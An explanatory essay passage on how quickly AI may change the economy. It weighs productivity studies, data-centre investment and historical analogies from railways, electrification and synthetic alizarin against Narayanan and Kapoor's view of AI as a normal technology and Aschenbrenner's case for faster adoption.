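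More direct measurements vary with the job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents whose software began to suggest replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more. The suggestions appeared in the chat window the agents already used, so the company had little to reorganise. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared what 25,000 workers in 11 Danish occupations said about chatbots with payroll records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on users' pay or hours. Both studies cover models that are now several generations old.

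Building AI has had a clearer effect on the American economy as a whole than using it. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. This is small for such a large boom because most of the money pays for imports. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%. Furman thought it was still debatable whether AI had raised productivity at all, and that any gain was small.

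Between 1830 and 1850, the growing stock of track and engines on British railways added 0.14 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while improvements in how efficiently the railways ran added only 0.02. Between 1850 and 1870, efficiency improvements added 0.14 points a year. A building boom can therefore come well before the benefits, but it doesn't guarantee them.

### Is AI a normal technology?

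Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, the first use of those products, and the slower changes in firms, laws and habits that follow. Better models directly speed up the first stage, but the last depends on how fast people and institutions can change, which they think hasn't increased much since electrification.

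Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the comparison with personal computers makes AI adoption look faster than it should, because an early PC cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot can be free.

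Kishtainy similarly expects AI's full effect to require broad reorganisation, but notes that computing brought benefits faster than steam did and that AI may be faster still. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that institutions eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, including the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. This understates the harm of that exchange, which killed most of the people in the Americas and destroyed their largest states. Makrehchi also suggests a useful test, which is whether labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

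The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the lag depends on what AI can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the chatbots of the time were hard to integrate because firms had to work out how to use them, but that an AI able to do a whole remote job would need much less preparation. It could join the company's messaging system, read the documents, ask questions and start work, as a new employee does. He therefore expected companies to skip much of the slow reorganisation, and the economic effect to arrive quite suddenly once such systems existed.

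On this view, AI could be more like alizarin than like the electric motor. Firms already have jobs that AI could fill, just as printers already had vats for red dye. The reward would also be far larger, since madder was worth about £3 million a year, while wages and salaries are more than half of national income in most rich countries. Electricity brought its big gains only after people redesigned the factory, but replacing workers one at a time would be an enormous change if the replacements were much cheaper.

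The history of alizarin also shows what could slow this down. The synthetic dye was ready before the supply of anthracene needed to make it, and an AI workforce would have to wait longer for chips and power stations. A second dye in synthetic alizarin spoiled some dyers' results, and an AI that does 95% of a job well may cause similar trouble with the other 5%. A company that still needs a person for that 5% is like the farmer who kept horses for weeding. It can give one person the leftover parts of several jobs, but doing so means reorganising the work.

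New firms could avoid much of this. A company that starts with AI workers has no old departments to rearrange, just as the first railway companies had no barges to replace. It could take customers from older firms even if those firms never changed. This seems most likely in software, design or marketing, where newcomers need little equipment and few permits. It is much less likely in hospitals, schools, courts and electricity supply, where they need licences, buildings or public money. Britain's railway companies needed an Act of Parliament for each line, but Parliament passed hundreds of them.

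Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for AI that helps people with parts of their jobs, which is how most people have used it so far. The earlier lags are a weaker guide to AI that can do entire jobs, because none of the earlier machines could learn a new role by reading instructions. The delay before new technologies arrive has also fallen over the long term, which counts against assuming that AI will take as long as electricity did. Adopters also have less reason to wait for a better version. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1918 was stuck with it, while a company that subscribes to an AI model can usually switch to the next one within days.

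Falling wages could slow the adoption of AI. Farmers gave up horses when labour became expensive, but AI that competes with workers may make their labour cheaper. According to Kishtainy, many of Manchester's hand-loom weavers kept working after power looms arrived, even as their pay collapsed, some for 18 hours a day. If office workers also accepted lower wages, employers would have less reason to replace them, and AI would spread more slowly than its abilities alone would suggest.
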